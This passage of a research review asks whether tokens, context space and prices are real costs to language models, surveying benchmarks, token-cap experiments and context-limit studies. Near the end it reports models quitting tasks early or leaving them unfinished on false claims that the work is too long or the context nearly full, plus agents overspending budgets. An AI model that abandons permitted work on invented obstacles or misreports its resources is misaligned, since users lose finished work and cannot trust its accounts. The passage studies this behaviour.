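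The benchmark has 304 tasks, mostly adapted from existing collections of questions, and a good agent has to spend more on some than on others. In 115 of them, the answer is in a source that only deep research can reach. In another 72, an ordinary search finds the answer, so deep research is a waste. In most of the others, the agent has to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one. Ten rest on a false premise, so the agent should check the evidence and give up.

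The three agents that used this price list did badly. Claude Sonnet looked at the evidence it needed and found the right answer within the budget on 24 percent of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17.4 percent and GPT-5.4 on 3.9 percent. One question asked which comics brand a song on a 1977 album refers to. The budget was 480 units, and a run with deep research would have cost 322 in total. GPT-5.4 spent 228 units on ordinary searches and then gave up with 252 left, 8 too few for deep research.

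Wu and colleagues tested whether agents take their budget into account by keeping prices fixed and varying how much the agent could spend. They first gave GPT-5.4 the 115 tasks that require deep research, with budgets of 202, 370 and 644 units. The whole route to the answer costs about 322 units, so the agent could afford it only at the two higher budgets. GPT-5.4 used deep research on none of the tasks at 202 units, one (0.9 percent) at 370 and three (2.6 percent) at 644.

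The price probably doesn't explain this apparent extreme thrift. In 64 to 79 percent of these runs, GPT-5.4 used no tools at all, not even those that cost only a few units. We can only see that a price deters a buyer who would buy at some lower price, and GPT-5.4 bought very little even when prices were low. In the earlier equation, it may have a low *a*, meaning a general reluctance to use tools, which would make any weight on the cost nearly invisible.

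The second comparison used the 72 tasks that a cheap search can solve, with budgets of 90, 240 and 480 units.

| Agent | Average spending at 90 / 240 / 480 units | Share of tasks with deep research |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34 / 62 / 90 | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 122 / 161 / 191 | 0% / 0% / 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 / 191 / 248 | 1.4% / 1.4% / 19.4% |

All three models spent more when their budgets were larger, although the tasks were the same and did not require the extra spending. Gemini's use of deep research rose from one task to 14 at the highest budget. Of the three budgets, only the highest covers the price of 260, so Gemini does seem to have adjusted its choices to its budget, even though the tasks did not require deep research.

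These results show how sensitive the agents are to costs, but not whether they want information for its own sake. Gemini had money to spare and bought information it could have done without, much as Bennett's participants did. But Bennett's participants knew their information was useless, whereas Gemini had a question to answer, and deep research is a reasonable way to make sure of an answer. The researchers had checked that the cheap evidence was enough, but Gemini may not have realized it.

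We can learn less about cost from these experiments than we might expect from the price list. With a budget of 90 units, Claude and Gemini spent more than 90 on average. In the main runs, they went over budget on 74 and 99 percent of the cheap tasks, respectively. The researchers counted a run as a failure if the agent overspent, but the agent could keep buying, so the budget wasn't binding. The comparisons also varied the budget but never the price, and the two kinds of change can have quite different effects. For example, a rich person may buy more coffee than a poor one even if neither would notice a small rise in its price.

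Wu and colleagues also ran four agents, including Claude Code, in a different setup. They calculated the costs reported for these runs with a formula based on how long the run took and how many files the agent changed. The agents never saw this formula, so the costs existed only in the researchers' records, and Wu and colleagues rightly decline to draw conclusions from them about how economical the agents were.

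Their tests used one prompt and one run per task at each budget, so ordinary rewording of the prompt might change the numbers. But the general finding that showing a model a price doesn't guarantee that the price affects its choices fits the placebo result from Nabi and colleagues.

### When something else weighs the price

A system can respond to prices perfectly even if they don't affect the language model inside it. In *The Curious Language Model*, Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues (2025) built such a system, CuriosiTree, and tested it in a simulated clinic where the model plays a doctor diagnosing a patient. The doctor can think for a while (cost 1), search Wikipedia (1), ask the patient a question (2) or order a laboratory test (3).

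On each turn, the language model proposes five actions of each kind, which makes 20. For each one it also imagines what the result might be and which of the diagnoses under consideration would survive it. An ordinary algorithm then gives each action a score:

score = expected information gain − *λ* × cost

The information gain is larger when the action would rule out more of the possible diagnoses. The number *λ*, which Cooper and colleagues set to 0.1, determines how much the cost matters. Suppose that a question and a laboratory test would each rule out half of the diagnoses. Both then have a gain of −log(½), or about 0.69 using natural logarithms. The question scores 0.69 − 0.2 = 0.49 and the test scores 0.69 − 0.3 = 0.39, so the system asks the question. It continues until it is confident enough to make a diagnosis. If it uses up its budget first, it makes no diagnosis.

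If the researchers doubled *λ*, the system would spend less on information, even though the language model inside it had not changed. A plot of its purchases against their price would slope downwards, as demand does for people, but the slope would measure a number the researchers had set. Cooper and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They wanted to make diagnosis cheaper and more accurate, and the information was useful for that. But many agents now run inside software that limits or ranks their actions, so anyone who wants to know what the model values must first find out which part of the system is making the choice.

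In one of Cooper and colleagues' comparisons, a prompted language model did the weighing. It scored each action for how informative it was relative to its cost, and the system took the action with the highest score. This version mostly chose to think. Thinking was one of the two lowest-cost actions, but that can't be the whole explanation, because searching Wikipedia cost the same. In the results the paper reports in most detail, where the patient has lupus, this version also made the right diagnosis less often than CuriosiTree, which does the weighing with a one-line formula.

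### Whether paying would count as curiosity at all

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that it is premature to call language models curious. They take their definition of curiosity from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. Early researchers in that field rewarded programs for finding surprises, which led to the "noisy TV" problem. A program rewarded this way will watch static forever, because static never becomes predictable. Later researchers therefore rewarded programs for improving their predictions. A program can't get better at predicting static, so it earns no reward for watching it.

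On this view, a curious agent must predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions, improve those predictions using what it observes, choose actions because it expects to learn from them, and keep what it has learned after the text has left its context window. A fifth requirement, that the agent find its own questions, applies only to open-ended research. For example, an agent studying a new material is acting curiously if it has rival hypotheses and runs the experiment that would best decide between them, but is merely sampling if it thinks up many experiments and runs them in any order.

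Amayuelas and colleagues say that current agents only sample, because a language model's weights stay fixed while it works. They consider the objection that models predict better as they read more, and accept that this may satisfy the first two requirements. But they argue that nothing makes the model choose actions in order to learn, and that whatever it learned disappears along with the text. They also cite *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), which reports that agents often come across the solution to their task and fail to use it.

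The point about memory is fair, although Amayuelas and colleagues partly concede that an agent could get around it by keeping notes. The claim about how models choose their actions is harder to accept without a test, because a model with fixed internal settings can still follow a rule such as "prefer the more informative option". They recognize this elsewhere in the paper, where they say that if nobody can inspect how a system chooses, the right conclusion is that curiosity "has not been demonstrated". That is a much weaker claim than saying that current agents lack curiosity.

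They suggest a behavioural test for such cases, in which the agent chooses between actions that are about equally useful for its task and should prefer the more informative one. The information is again free, so the test has the weakness described at the start. It would be a better test if the agent had to give up something small to take the informative action.

Their definition may also exclude more than they intend. Bennett's participants paid to learn a lottery result a little early. Knowing one result doesn't help anyone predict the next, so a definition based on improving predictions would not count these people as curious. If we still want to call them curious, we should also count a language model that gave up something it needed for equally useless news, even if it learned nothing lasting.

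## Does spending tokens cost a model anything?

Tokens can serve as a charge for information only if using them leaves the model worse off. They seem like a natural choice because they are easy to count and companies already put prices on them. A researcher could, for example, offer a model a useless fact that takes 500 tokens to read and see whether it accepts.

### Who pays the bill

Companies that run language models charge customers by the token. Output tokens usually cost the most because the model has to generate them one at a time, as Bai, Huang and colleagues explain in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026). Text the model reads for the first time costs less, and text the company has already processed and stored costs even less. Customers pay for all of these tokens even when the model fails at the task.

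Bai and colleagues had eight models work as agents on 500 real software problems. These jobs used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, mostly because the software feeds the agent's whole history back into the model at every step. The cost of reading something therefore depends on when the agent reads it. If an agent reads a 500-token fact and then takes 30 more steps, the model receives those 500 tokens 31 times, for a total of 15,500 tokens, mostly charged at the lower rate for stored text. If the agent reads the same fact at its last step, the model receives it only once.

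In either case the customer pays the bill, and paying it changes nothing in the model. A model may still use fewer tokens if the prompt mentions the bill, but this doesn't show that the model is losing anything. Similarly, a dinner guest may skip the lobster because somebody else is paying, even though ordering it wouldn't cost the guest anything.

A token cap can affect the model's own work, because the software stops the run at the limit even if the model is halfway through a task. If a model has 2,000 tokens left and needs 1,800 to complete its task, reading the 500-token fact will leave it too few to finish. (Reading also takes up space in the context window, which is a separate cost.) So tokens can serve as a price only if the cap is binding and the model has something it is trying to finish.

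### Habits of brevity

A model may also be sparing with tokens because its developers punished long answers in training. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A simple score with a length penalty looks like this:

score = (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong) − *k* × (number of tokens)

If *k* is 0.0001, a right answer scores 0.8 if it takes 2,000 tokens and 0.5 if it takes 5,000. Training will then favor the shorter answer.

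Developers limit token use in several ways, which Sun, Kwon and colleagues summarize in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026). Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling with a penalty for every token and a setting for how much effort to make. Kimi K3 lost reward only when it exceeded a token budget for the problem, which included its reasoning and the text it sent to its tools. DeepSeek-V4 learned from specialist models that had trained under different length penalties. For Alibaba's Qwen3, software interrupts the reasoning when it reaches the budget, so the limit works even if the model hasn't learned to use fewer tokens.

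After training, using more tokens no longer lowers the model's score. If the model still keeps its answers short, it does so out of habit from training, and it is debatable whether that habit counts as a cost.

There is a reasonable case that we should, because a motive can be real even if the conditions that produced it are gone. Humans presumably dislike pain because, over a long history, animals that ignored injuries died, yet a heat probe still hurts when it does no damage. The starlings that Vasconcelos and colleagues tested may have followed a rule that made sense in the wild but lost them food in the laboratory.

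However, a habit of writing short answers may be only a matter of style. If spending tokens is a cost to the model, the model should also give up other things to save them, including in situations unlike its training. Length penalties mostly apply to what a model writes, so a model could write very briefly and still be willing to read anything it is given. An experiment that charges the model for *reading* a useless fact might therefore not trigger the habit.

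The form of the penalty should matter too. A penalty on every token gives a model some reason to avoid even a small purchase, while a penalty for going over budget gives it no reason to save until it nears the limit. If two models buy different amounts of useless information, that might be because their developers used different penalties, not because one model is more curious.

### A cap with and without a warning

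A cap is easy to add or remove, unlike a model's training. Nabi and colleagues ran 5,835 trials to test how a cap affects coding agents and whether telling them about it helps. Their main experiment used 136 short Python programs, each with a bug. The model submitted a complete corrected program, received only the number of hidden tests it had passed, and could then try again, up to ten times.

The cap was 1,532 tokens, which was meant to cover about two attempts. The software counted every token the model read and wrote, and did not start another attempt that might take the total over the cap.

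The experiment had five conditions, with four runs of each program in every condition, for a total of 544 runs. In two conditions, the prompt gave the size of the budget and explained that both input and output counted towards it. In another condition, the prompt instead contained a placebo of about the same length, which described the task as "one item in a batch of automated program-repair evaluations run on this system".

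| Sentence in the prompt | Cap enforced? | Runs solved | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Budget | No | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| None | Yes | 53.5% | 630 |
| Placebo | Yes | 60.7% | 602 |
| Budget | Yes | 57.9% | 609 |

The silent cap lowered the share of solved runs by 20 percentage points, but it also cut the tokens used per solved run from 13,720 to 1,179.

Without the placebo, the researchers would probably have concluded that announcing the cap helps. Runs with the announcement did 4.4 points better than runs with a silent cap (95% interval 0.7 to 8.1). But runs with the placebo, which contained no information about tokens, did 7.2 points better than runs with a silent cap (4.0 to 10.5). The difference between the announcement and the placebo was −2.8 points (−6.2 to +0.7). This interval rules out effects of 10 points or more, which the researchers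 had decided in advance were the ones that interested them, but it does not show that the effect is zero.

They also tried other caps and wordings. The announcement had seemed to help by 7.4 points in a small set of classic bugs with a tight cap, so they repeated the comparison on the 136 programs with a cap of 1,000 tokens. There it did 4.2 points worse than the placebo (−8.1 to −0.2). With a countdown of the remaining tokens at every turn, the model solved 58.0 percent, against 58.7 percent with a neutral message at every turn. It solved 56.5 percent when told to plan its work within the budget, and 54.3 percent when warned that the attempt would end if it went over. These smaller tests had only 138 runs per condition, so they can't rule out modest effects.

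### What the cap shows about cost

The 20-point drop shows that the cap had an effect, but not that the model registered it. The software ended the runs, and a program that tried random corrections would also solve fewer bugs if somebody stopped it early. The drop therefore doesn't prove that the cap, unlike the announcement, is a real cost to the model.

In the silent condition, the model had no sign of the cap until the run ended and it had no decisions left to make, so it couldn't have responded even if it cared about running out. We therefore can't estimate *d*, the weight on delivered cost in the earlier equation, from this condition. To estimate it, we would need to give the model more to do after it reached the cap, such as a second task with fewer tokens available.

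The announcement came early enough for the model to respond to it, but it seems to have changed very little. The model used 609 tokens per run with the cap announcement and 602 with the placebo.

When the prompt gave a budget that nobody enforced, the model used about six times that budget on average, which resembles the overspending that Wu and colleagues saw in EcoAgent-Bench. It still used 8 percent fewer tokens than it did with no added sentence, and its success rate was 2.9 points higher (0.7 to 5.1). But Nabi and colleagues did not test a placebo sentence without a cap. With a cap, the placebo had raised success by more than 2.9 points, so adding any sentence might explain the difference.

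The model had few ways to save tokens, though. As long as the program failed its tests, the software prompted the model for another attempt, and every attempt had to contain a whole program. The model could leave out explanations or stop sending code, which ended the run after three replies. Neither would help it fix the bug. Running out of tokens might matter a lot to a model, and a warning might still not improve its results, because it has no faster way to find the bug.

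For this reason the experiment provides little evidence about willingness to pay. It measured how many bugs the model fixed and gave the model nothing else to spend tokens on. Someone studying curiosity would have to let the model spend tokens on something optional, such as a useless fact about the program's history, and test whether it does so less often when the token cap is low enough to constrain it.

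The results may also not carry over to better models. The main model tested, a version of Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion parameters, was small by current standards. The researchers also quantized it, storing its weights less precisely so that it would run on ordinary processors. The second model was smaller still. It succeeded in 11.1 percent of its runs without a cap and none with one, so its results couldn't show whether announcements help. Nabi and colleagues had planned to test a leading commercial model on larger software projects, but they had no budget for it. On a larger project, an agent chooses which files to read and which tests to run, so it has many more ways to save tokens.

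The placebo is another weak point. The researchers tested only one wording, which mentions an evaluation, so the model may have done better because the sentence suggested it was being tested. If so, a neutral sentence might have helped less, and the budget sentence would have looked better in comparison. Nabi and colleagues think it more likely that any extra sentence changes how the model responds, but acknowledge that they can't rule out the first explanation. Curiosity experiments need a placebo whichever explanation is right.

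### Can models track what they spend?

A buyer can respond sensibly to a price only if they have some idea what it is. Bennett's participants could see that the cards cost 5 cents. A model that decides to look something up often doesn't know how many tokens this will take.

Bai and colleagues asked their eight models to predict how many tokens they would use on each software problem. The models had a worked example and could look through the code and run commands before answering. The highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which means the predictions accounted for about 15 percent of the variation. Input was usually harder to predict than output, and every model underestimated both. Two of the older Claude models used more than twice as many tokens on the prediction as on the task.

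When a model worked on the same problem four times, the run with the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run with the fewest. This random variation made perfect forecasts impossible, but it doesn't explain why the forecasts were too low and not just inaccurate.

Models may estimate their needs better once they have started work. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, carry out tasks without a limit, and recorded every step. They then showed each model its own record up to some point, along with how much it had used so far, and asked how much more it would need. The model could answer with a range or say that it could no longer finish within the budget. The tasks were solving a box-pushing puzzle, answering questions with a search tool, repairing software, and running a warehouse, where the budget consisted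 of money, time and storage space, not tokens.

All five models were too optimistic on all four tasks, giving ranges that were more often too low than too high. In successful runs on the three tasks with token budgets, the true figure fell within the range at most 46 percent of the time, and for Qwen3 235B on the search task it never did. The models didn't have to count what they had already used, because the researchers told them.

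Being good at a task didn't make a model much better at forecasting. On the search task, Claude Opus 4.7 answered the most questions correctly, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave better ranges. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget.

The forecasts were still useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that ending a run as soon as the model predicted failure would save 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lower the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

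The model didn't stop by itself, but that doesn't necessarily mean it didn't mind wasting tokens. The original runs had no limit, and nobody asked for a forecast until afterwards, so it had nothing to gain by stopping. Bai and colleagues saw something similar without such forecasts. Their models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them could solve than on the 230 that all of them could. The difference was about 2 million tokens for Kimi K2, but less than half a million for GPT-5. Some models evidently give up sooner than others, but they may just be better at recognizing a dead end, not more reluctant to use tokens.

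People also tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, and nobody concludes from this that their time is worthless to them. A model's poor forecasts therefore don't show that tokens cost it nothing. But experimenters shouldn't ask a model to spend "however many tokens it takes" to find something out, because a model that underestimates the number will look more curious than it is. It would be better to offer a text of fixed length and state the length. Even then, the countdown experiment suggests that a model may not change its behavior when it can see exactly how much it has left.

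### Are tokens like effort?

People often put effort into getting information, such as by walking to a library or working through a difficult book. Most people avoid effort when they can get the same thing without it, so the effort they make is some evidence of how much they want to know. Generating tokens is the closest thing a language model has to effort, so perhaps a model would also avoid a long answer if a short one got it the same thing.

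There is some evidence that tokens measure how hard a problem is. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, gave two open models from OpenAI six kinds of reasoning problems that people had also solved. Both models write out their reasoning before answering. On every kind of problem, the models tended to use more tokens where people took longer, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.91. Having to carry a digit in addition or subtraction makes people noticeably slower when the problem is in numerals but not when it is in words, and the larger model's token use showed the same pattern.

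This makes tokens a fair measure of how much work a problem requires, but not evidence that the work is unwelcome. A washing machine uses more water for a larger load but has no reason to prefer small loads. We have separate evidence that people find effort unwelcome, because they choose the easier of two equally good options. We would need the same kind of evidence for a model.

Many models also have an effort setting, which the operator can turn up to make the model reason more. If spending tokens were costly to a model, we might expect it to use few tokens on easy problems even at a high setting. Hu and Wang found that the setting hardly changed how many tokens their models used on arithmetic. They suggest that it sets an upper limit, while training determines how many tokens the model uses. They also report that the setting didn't affect how well token counts matched human response times,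 but their statistical tests of this were inconclusive. A large effect would be surprising, since the setting barely changed the number of tokens.

Sun and colleagues found nearly the opposite with eight newer models. They looked only at tasks that a model solved at every effort level, so the extra reasoning gained nothing. These tasks cost up to 42 times as much at the highest level as at the lowest. Running GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, for example, cost an average of $0.27 at low effort and $1.24 at the highest level tested. Sun and colleagues say the effort setting acts more like a fixed multiplier than an upper limit.

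Both findings may be right. A model has little more to do on a simple sum, but an agent working on software can always run another test, and Sun and colleagues found that agents checked their work more at higher effort. The findings also came from different models. If the effort setting does work like a multiplier, the models showed little sign of reluctance to spend tokens, since they kept working well past the point where a run with fewer tokens had succeeded. However, the operator had in effect asked for more work, and a conscientious employee might also do more than necessary when asked to take extra care.

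Sun and colleagues also let the model set its own effort level, which is a more revealing test. Their prompt warned that longer thinking costs more money and takes more time, and told the model to choose the lowest level it believed would solve the task. Its choices were not consistently better than random. This shows that models are poor at judging in advance how much effort a task needs. It doesn't show whether they dislike effort, since the prompt told them to save it. Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save effort. On tasks it could solve at every setting, GPT-5.6 Luna took an average of 21.5 steps with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and the tasks cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning off.

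A curiosity experiment that charges in tokens should therefore use the same effort setting throughout. Otherwise a model may read more useless text just because the operator has set it to do more of everything.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* comes closest to testing whether models avoid work. It had five older models, including GPT-4o, rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. The models gave low ratings to repetitive or exhausting tasks, such as counting from one to a billion, which one model described as repetitive and slow. In separate sessions, the models had to choose one of two tasks and do it. When a model chose the same task both times it saw a pair, it had rated that task about 12 points higher on average than the other.

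However, the models never did the work. The results section describes them as carrying out the task they chose, but according to the methods, the researchers stopped each reply just before the work began. The models couldn't have known this, so they may well have made the same choices if they'd had to do the work. But they were still responding to a stated cost. Each choice took place in a new session, and no model could spend thousands of tokens on a dull task and then choose differently.

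The researchers also used answer length as a sign of effort. Models wrote somewhat longer answers to tasks they had rated as more motivating, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.30. These correlations fit the idea that motivation increases effort, but they may just reflect the kind of task. Explaining code gets a high rating and takes many words, while declining to count to a billion can take one sentence.

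Adding a sentence before the same task avoids this problem. Models wrote more after a warning that they could lose money and less after a statement that the task was futile. But the futility statement also included the words "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction to write less. The money warning has no such wording, although a model might write more after it just because people usually try harder when they could lose money.

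Imitation would also explain the ratings, which matched what people expected a typical person to feel (a correlation of 0.47) at least as well as what they expected of an AI system (0.39). The models even gave high motivation ratings to volunteering at an animal shelter, which they cannot do and which would use no tokens. When a model writes that it would rather not count to a billion, it may be repeating what people say about tedious work. Researchers could test whether the tokens themselves matter by offering a model two versions of the same dull task, one ten times as long as the other, and having it complete the one it picks.

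## Does giving up context space cost a model anything?

A useless document also takes up room in the context window. Even stored text that companies charge less for takes up just as much room, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows*. The document can push out text that the model needs later, or make the model less accurate while there is still room.

### When the window is full

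What happens at the context limit depends on the software around the model. Anthropic's developer service rejects a prompt that is too long and cuts off an answer that reaches the end of the window. Chat apps may drop the oldest messages instead. For long jobs, Anthropic recommends compaction, which replaces the earlier text with a summary so the model can continue.

Compacting a model's context into a summary loses information. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on long research and programming tasks. Of three rules the models had to follow, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

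*KVMem* (2026) explains why better summaries can't fully solve this. Two different histories can produce the same summary. If a later question depends on the difference between them, the model can't answer it reliably, because it sees the same text in both cases. To prevent this, whoever writes the summary would have to know in advance which details will matter.

Software can also keep the full record outside the context window and let the model look things up again, as Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes. A model that gives up context space then only has to look the information up again when it needs it. An experiment that makes a model give up context space in exchange for information has to prevent such lookups.

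Losing text can even help a model. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, gave open models questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. When the software summarized Qwen3.5's history each time it reached 32,000 tokens, the model's accuracy on one set of questions rose from 35.0 to 46.6 percent, and it used its tools more than twice as often. Xia and colleagues think the summaries helped by removing traces of failed searches, which had been leading the model to give up.

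### When there is still room

Extra text can also lower accuracy well before the window is full, though researchers disagree about why. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the facts at the start of a prompt and the question at the end, with essays or blank space between them. With prompts of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2 percent.

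The commercial models that Du and colleagues tested varied widely. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on the exam problems and Claude 3.5 lost 67.6, while Gemini gained 6.2 points on school mathematics. The researchers also hid the filler from the open models, leaving only the facts and the question for them to use. Accuracy still fell by at least 7.9 percent, and the researchers concluded that length alone reduces accuracy.

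Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes this because hiding the filler leaves a long gap between the facts and the question, and such gaps never occur in training. In Liu's own test, small open models had to find a four-digit code, such as "the secret code of the river", in a long text. With 32,000 tokens of neutral text, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters was right at least 96 percent of the time. When Liu hid the same text, the model was right about half the time. When Liu replaced the neutral text with similar sentences about codes, some of which gave a different code for the river, accuracy dropped to between 11 and 21 percent.

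The mechanism is fairly simple. A model divides its attention among all the text in its window, and the share that goes to the sentence it needs is:

share = *e*^*s* / (*e*^*s* + the sum of *e*^*sⱼ* over all the other text)

Here *s* measures how well the needed sentence matches the model's query, and each *sⱼ* does the same for another piece of text. Unrelated text scores low and adds little to the sum. Another sentence that scores as high as the needed one cuts the share by up to half. Liu found that this share predicted the model's errors much better than length did, but did not test whether changing the share would change the errors.

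How much a useless document hurts performance therefore depends on what it says, and even the type of filler matters. The same Qwen model scored 59.1 percent on exam questions without filler, 57.5 percent with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0 percent with about the same amount of blank space. The blank-space results of Du and colleagues may thus exaggerate how much an ordinary document would hurt performance.

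Irrelevant text seems to do little harm to newer and larger models. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), irrelevant text changed the average scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 by between −2.1 and +0.3 points, depending on how much they reasoned. Individual answers did change, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out. Scores fall more when inputs are much longer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and the median model scored 10.4 points lower at the longer length. Reading a few thousand tokens of irrelevant text may barely lower a strong model's scores, so most of the penalty in an experiment will have to come from pushing needed text out of the context.

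### A worked example

Suppose that a model has a window of 20,000 tokens and has read 14 files of 1,000 tokens each. It will soon have to answer a question about one of them, and each file is equally likely to come up. Before the question arrives, the model may open a document of 8,000 tokens that has nothing to do with the files. (The question and answer are short enough to ignore.)

The files and the document come to 22,000 tokens. If the software drops the oldest text first, the first two files disappear. Suppose that the model answers correctly 90 percent of the time with only the files in its window, and 87 percent of the time if the document is there too but the file it needs has survived. If that file is gone, it has to guess among four answers and is right 25 percent of the time. Its expected accuracy is:

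- without the document: 90 percent
- with the document: (12/14 × 87) + (2/14 × 25) ≈ 78.1 percent

The price of the document is about 11.9 points of accuracy. The lost files account for 9.3 of these and the distraction for 2.6. If the distraction stays the same, the experimenter can set the price by changing the length of the document:

| Length of document | Files lost | Expected accuracy | Price in points |
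|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 tokens | 0 | 87.0% | 3.0 |
| 8,000 tokens | 2 | 78.1% | 11.9 |
| 10,000 tokens | 4 | 69.3% | 20.7 |
| 12,000 tokens | 6 | 60.4% | 29.6 |

These accuracies are invented. To measure real ones, the experimenter would load the document in randomly chosen rounds and leave it out of the others.

The number of points the model loses also depends heavily on how the software handles the overflow. If the model opens the document before it reads the files, the software drops the start of the document and keeps all the files. If the software writes a summary, a good one will leave out the useless document first, and the loss will be close to zero. If the software rejects anything over 20,000 tokens, the model can't answer at all and loses the full 90 points.

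### What this price still needs

Context space is an attractive cost to use because the experimenter doesn't have to make anything up. A model that has lost a file can't answer questions about it, whatever it has been told about files, whereas points may buy nothing even if the prompt calls them valuable. The experimenter can also impose the loss without mentioning it in the prompt, so the model has no description of a cost to follow.

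This is not quite as natural as it sounds, because most of Anthropic's current models have windows of a million tokens, and 8,000 tokens is less than 1 percent of that. To make the budget matter, the experimenter would have to fill the window with other material or impose a much smaller limit in software. In the second case, the experimenter's software would remove the files, though the model would still need them.

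The model must also be able to foresee the harm. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that long irrelevant inputs changed how much three open models reasoned about the same mathematics problems, usually shortening their reasoning. Qwen3-32B briefly noted in its written reasoning that the text was irrelevant and moved on. If such text did lower a model's accuracy, the model might never recognize the text as the cause.

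Lost files are even harder to learn from, because the evidence disappears with them. A model may have nothing left in its window to show that it ever had the first two files. The experimenter could report the model's score after each round, or warn it beforehand. *ContextBudget* (2026) describes software that gives search agents such a warning before a new document loads:

remaining room = (window − 1,000) − (current text + new document)

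The 1,000 tokens are a safety margin. In the example, the agent would learn that it had −3,000 tokens left, and could shorten its older text to make room. Warning the agent makes this a stated cost again, although the statement is true.

Warnings may become less necessary as models get better at judging what they can finish. When Lin and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to predict whether it could complete a task within its budget, its accuracy rose from 25.5 percent to about 90 percent.

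A model that foresees the harm has a reason to avoid it only if it wants to answer the later question correctly, and that goal came from the prompt. Without a later task, filling the window costs the model nothing. Protecting that goal still counts as registering a cost, just as saving points for the exit did in the earlier game. But how much context space a model will give up for information then depends on how much it cares about the task as well as how much it wants the information.

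A refusal is also ambiguous, because a conscientious assistant may ignore the document simply for being off topic. The experimenter can test this by repeating the offer with a 40,000-token window, which has room for everything. If the model refuses just as often, the lost space was probably not the reason.

### Telling a model how much room is left

Anthropic's software automatically gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 the size of their context window at the start and, after each tool use, the amount of space left.

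Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reported in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (September 2025) that the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety". Instructions at the start of the prompt didn't stop it, so the engineers repeated them at the end. They then found a better solution. When they switched on a window of a million tokens but let the model use only 200,000, it behaved normally.

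The model's behaviour therefore followed its estimate of the limit. It hurried when the real limit was far away, and stopped hurrying when its estimate was a million tokens, although Devin still capped it at 200,000. Cognition gives no figures and describes no controlled comparison, so this is an engineering team's observation, but both cases support the same conclusion.

A model that acts on a mistaken belief about its remaining context may still care how much it really has. Someone who thinks their bank balance is lower than it is will also save money they could have spent, and the test is whether they spend normally again once they see the true balance. Cognition's observations aren't encouraging on this point, since Sonnet 4.5 kept underestimating how many tokens it had left and gave very precise wrong numbers.

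Cognition also noticed that Sonnet 4.5 ran many tools at once early in a session and became more cautious near the context limit. Each tool adds its results to the window, so the model appears to be saving space. Cognition suspects that the model learned this in training. If so, the habit could persist even when the space has no further use.

Later models seem to have lost the tendency to hurry. In a post on long-running software projects, Anthropic says that summaries weren't enough to fix it in Sonnet 4.5, so its engineers had to clear the context window and have a new agent continue the work from notes. They could drop these resets with Claude Opus 4.5, and *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the behaviour as gone. Training may have changed. According to Anthropic's current guide, Opus 4.5 doesn't receive the running count, which may also matter.

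A running count can't be the whole explanation, because models without one also claim that tasks are too long. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 270 versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The longest version needed 4,095 moves, and all 270 fitted within the models' real limits. Other language models checked the written reasoning for claims that the task was too long. Claude Sonnet 3.7 made such claims in 73.4 percent of its failures and DeepSeek R1 in 66.3 percent, but Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10.7 percent.

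With the model and the number of disks held constant, accuracy was 15.3 points lower when a model expressed this worry. When asked afterwards how many tokens they had used, models that had expressed it overestimated by about 24 percent, and the others underestimated by 19 percent. Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that overestimating the work leads models to give up. But they asked for the estimates only after the attempt, and a model may cite length as an excuse when its attempt is going badly.

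Models can also stop early for reasons unrelated to space. The open models that Xia and colleagues tested often gave up on searches long before filling their context windows, which held 200,000 tokens or more. Among searches of similar length, the models gave up or settled for doubtful answers more often when more steps had failed.

Researchers could now test how a believed limit affects newer models. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature, in beta for Claude Opus 4.8 and a few other models, that shows the model a countdown of the tokens left for its whole job. The budget is advisory, and the countdown doesn't measure the space left in the context window. An experimenter could show a low countdown to a model with plenty of space, or a high one to a model that is about to lose its files, and see which limit affects its decision to open a useless document.

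## Are forgone points or coins a loss to a model?

Points are easier to charge than context space because an experimenter can create as many as the design needs and charge any number of them. However, a loss of points is also easier to fake, since a point is a number in the prompt and giving one up is a loss only if something else depends on it.

### What makes a point worth keeping

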